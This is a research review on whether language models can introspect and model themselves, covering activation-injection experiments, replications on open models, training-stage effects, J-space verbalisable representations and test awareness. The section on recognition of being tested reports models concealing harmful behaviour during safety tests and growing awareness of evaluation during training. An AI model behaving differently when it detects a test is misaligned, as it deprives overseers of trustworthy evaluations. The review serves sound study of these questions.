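Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found something similar with broader habits. They trained models to behave in particular ways, such as writing insecure code or taking risks, and the models could then describe these tendencies. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, could say that its code was insecure. It took the word "insecure" from human text, but the word applied to it because of its training.

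A simpler explanation is that the training made the model more likely to talk about risk or insecurity in general. Researchers could check this by asking the same model to describe other systems. If it called them all reckless too, its description of itself would not be evidence of a self-model.

### Detecting a change in one's own activations

As a language model processes text, each layer of the network passes on a long list of numbers called activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether a model notices when these numbers are changed. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey records the activations when a prompt asks the model to talk about bread, and subtracts the average for other words. He then adds the pattern to the activations while asking the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. The prompt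 is the same whether or not he injects anything, so the model can't get the answer from the text.

A trial counts as a success if the model reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then names the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials with the best settings. Anthropic's production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so it had not just become more agreeable.

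The result depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, 2 of 50 replies suggested it had noticed the injected concept. He describes the ability as highly unreliable.

Two teams have since repeated the experiment on models whose parameters are public. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested two of the largest such models with 821 concepts and counted only coherent replies. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied Google's smaller Gemma 3, in both its released version and a version that had only been pretrained.

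| Model | Reported an injection when there was one | Reported an injection when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 235 billion parameters | Up to 54% | 0 of 30 trials |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | Up to 32% | 0 of 50 trials |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion, weak injections | 11% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion, after pretraining only | 40 to 42% | 42% |

The last row shows why false alarms matter. The pretrained Gemma model reported injections more often than the released version did, but it reported them just as often when nothing had been injected.

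Detecting an injection was much easier than naming the injected concept. Qwen and Llama named the right concept in at most 14 and 13 per cent of trials, respectively. When Qwen named the wrong one, it answered "apple" 75 per cent of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a disturbance without detecting its content. They found little sign that injections made the models answer yes to questions in general, but the prompt's framing may have produced some of the positive answers. When a similarly framed prompt asked Qwen whether it felt as though it had hands, it answered yes in 29 per cent of trials with one of the settings that worked well, though it reported injections more often.

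Singh and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish injections into their activations from other anomalies. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but the activations were left unchanged. Two models that had reproduced Lindsey's result often reported injections in these trials too. When asked to choose between an altered prompt, altered activations and no change, one model did little better than chance and the other mostly answered that nothing had changed.

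Their results suggest that the models respond to anything unusual. Singh and colleagues add that a program could report "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold. Such a threshold would be a self-model in the broad sense, because it provides information about an internal state, but a very crude one.

Experiments with random disturbances fit this explanation. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) found that no model reported a disturbance more than 12.6 per cent of the time when there was none. With the strongest random noise, most models reported one at least 95.9 per cent of the time.

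### Failures in smaller models

Some attempts to reproduce Lindsey's result have failed. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that injections made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model more inclined to answer yes to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater. This bias explained all of the model's apparent success. They caution that larger models may not have this problem.

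Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight models with up to 15 billion parameters and found no ability to report changes to their activations. From a pair of runs, one altered and one not, their answers would identify the altered one 50.07 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. A simple classifier that read the activations directly did detect the changes, with 75 per cent accuracy in one model and 95.8 per cent in another. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer but reported lower confidence after a change.

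A model trained specifically for this task passed Ferrara's test almost perfectly, so the test could detect the ability. But that result is weak evidence of what training for other purposes produces.

### How the ability to report arises

Macar and colleagues looked for the stage of training at which detection appears, using OLMo, a model whose developers publish versions from every stage. The model could not distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one after pretraining or after training on example answers. It first distinguished them after preference training, in which developers supply pairs of answers and gradient descent makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. At that stage, it reported an injection 9.8 percentage points more often when there was one than when there wasn't.

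Preference training is close to selection in the broad sense, because it strengthens the better of two variants. Training on the better answers alone did not produce the ability, so the comparison seems to matter. The ability still appeared when the researchers left out any one kind of training data. This is good evidence that training pressure can produce a limited ability to report internal states as a by-product, though the effect was small.

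Training can also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed Gemma's tendency to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while its false alarm rate rose only from 0 to 7.3 per cent. They suggest that developers had trained the model to deny having thoughts.

Pretraining alone is enough for a different task, locating a disturbance in the model's own activations. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, showed OLMo nine sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. With the best settings, the version without preference training chose correctly 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent by chance. So preference training may mainly teach a model when to say yes, using information that already affects its answers.

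But success at this task may require very little self-knowledge. A simple classifier found the disturbed sentence 99.1 per cent of the time, and 37.2 per cent of the time even when the network's parameters were still random. Later layers calculate their activations from earlier ones, so a large disturbance leaves traces whether or not the network has learned anything.

### What a model can put into words

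In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues studied which parts of a model's activity the model can report. For each word in the vocabulary of Anthropic's Claude, they averaged over a thousand texts to find the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. Only about 25 of these patterns are noticeably active at once. They use the name J-space for the combinations that such small sets of patterns can form.

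In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the pattern for "soccer" was active. When they replaced this pattern with the one for "rugby", Claude answered "Rugby".

They then split Claude's full pattern for each concept into the part inside the J-space, which typically accounted for 6 to 7 per cent of the total variance, and the rest. Swapping only the J-space part put the new concept among Claude's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest, even though they had scaled both changes to the same size. Lindsey's injection test gave a similar result.

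Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that part of this follows from their method, because they looked for patterns that affect what Claude says. The effect on silent reasoning is more surprising. According to Anthropic, Claude could still speak fluently and recall simple facts when the J-space was blocked, but it lost its higher-order abilities. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has experiences.

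The J-space would contain a self-model only if it held information about Claude itself. A thought about soccer doesn't qualify, even if Claude can report it. Gurnee and colleagues found some signs of such information after post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. When Claude played another character, for example, the word "fictional" became active, as if Claude were tracking the difference between the role and its usual behaviour. Post-training usually combines example answers with rewards, so comparing the model before and after it doesn't show which was responsible.

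### Recognition of being tested

Words such as "fake" and "fictional" also appeared in Claude's J-space during some safety tests. Suppressing them could reveal harmful behaviour that the model otherwise concealed, so recognising a test can affect what a model does.

There is evidence that training pressure increases models' recognition that they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that this recognition rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during a reinforcement-learning run, measured by what the model wrote in its reasoning.

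This is only indirect evidence of a self-model. A person who reads a record of a test can often tell that it was a test without having taken part. A model can likewise recognise a test from what people have written about AI testing and from clues such as an implausible story. It needs a self-model only to represent itself as the system under test. The increase may also partly reflect a greater tendency to mention tests, because a model can recognise one without saying so.

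A better experiment would put a model in the same scenario twice, once as the system being tested and once as a bystander while another system takes the test. If the model recognised the test equally often in both roles but became more careful only when it was being tested itself, that would be much better evidence that it represents itself.

### Whether models only repeat human talk about selves

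The main objection to the evidence from language models is that they learn from human writing, so a model that writes "I wasn't sure about that answer" may only be repeating a pattern from that writing. Lindsey accepts that this explains much of their apparent introspection.

Injection experiments rule out the simplest form of the objection that models' self-reports only imitate human text, because human text contains no information about which trials the researcher will change the model's activations on. But a model might crudely detect that something is unusual and then produce a human-sounding story about strange thoughts. Qwen's frequent answer of "apple" fits this explanation. People also invent plausible reasons for their own behaviour, so a made-up explanation doesn't prove that there was nothing to detect.

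Another control compares the model with an observer that sees only the text. Singh and colleagues applied it to experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. In one version, simple classifiers that saw only the input words matched or beat the models. In another, the labels reflected whether a sentence described unethical behaviour. When they replaced these with labels unrelated to the sentence's meaning, the model did little better than always giving the more common answer. The models had probably been using what the sentences meant, which requires no introspection.

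Researchers can also train a model to have a trait that no human text describes. In a 2025 study discussed by Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the factors in a choice. A model might learn to give a flat's light three times as much weight as its size. The models then reported their weights accurately. They can't have copied these numbers from human writing, so this is some of the best evidence that a language model can have a model of its own dispositions. However, the models may have stored this information during training rather than observed their choices as they made them.

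Even with these controls, the models have still learned from people what a thought or a preference is. To remove this influence, researchers could pretrain a model on text without descriptions of minds, reward it on tasks where knowing its own limits helps, and test for self-knowledge without using words. Agents that evolved from scratch would also avoid the problem, but those in the grid worlds showed no evidence of modelling themselves.

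### A self that lasts through time

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closest to testing for a self that lasts through time. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called the word an accident. But if he also injected the pattern for "bread" into Claude's activations before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional. It apparently used its earlier internal state, as well as the text, to judge whether the reply was its own.

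This link to the past spans only one turn of a conversation, and the model might produce it simply by comparing a word with the activations before it. Naphade and colleagues' ethical dilemmas concern the future, but only up to the end of the model's next answer. Neither experiment gave the model a reason to give something up now to benefit itself later.

A harder test would use the notes an agent leaves when it is interrupted partway through a long task. Researchers could vary whether the same agent or an unfamiliar system will finish the work. An agent that represents itself as lasting might, when writing for itself, leave out what it will still know and warn about mistakes it tends to make. Such notes could also come from a learned habit of writing notes to oneself. To rule that out, researchers could first change the agent's abilities through training and see whether its notes change to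 match.
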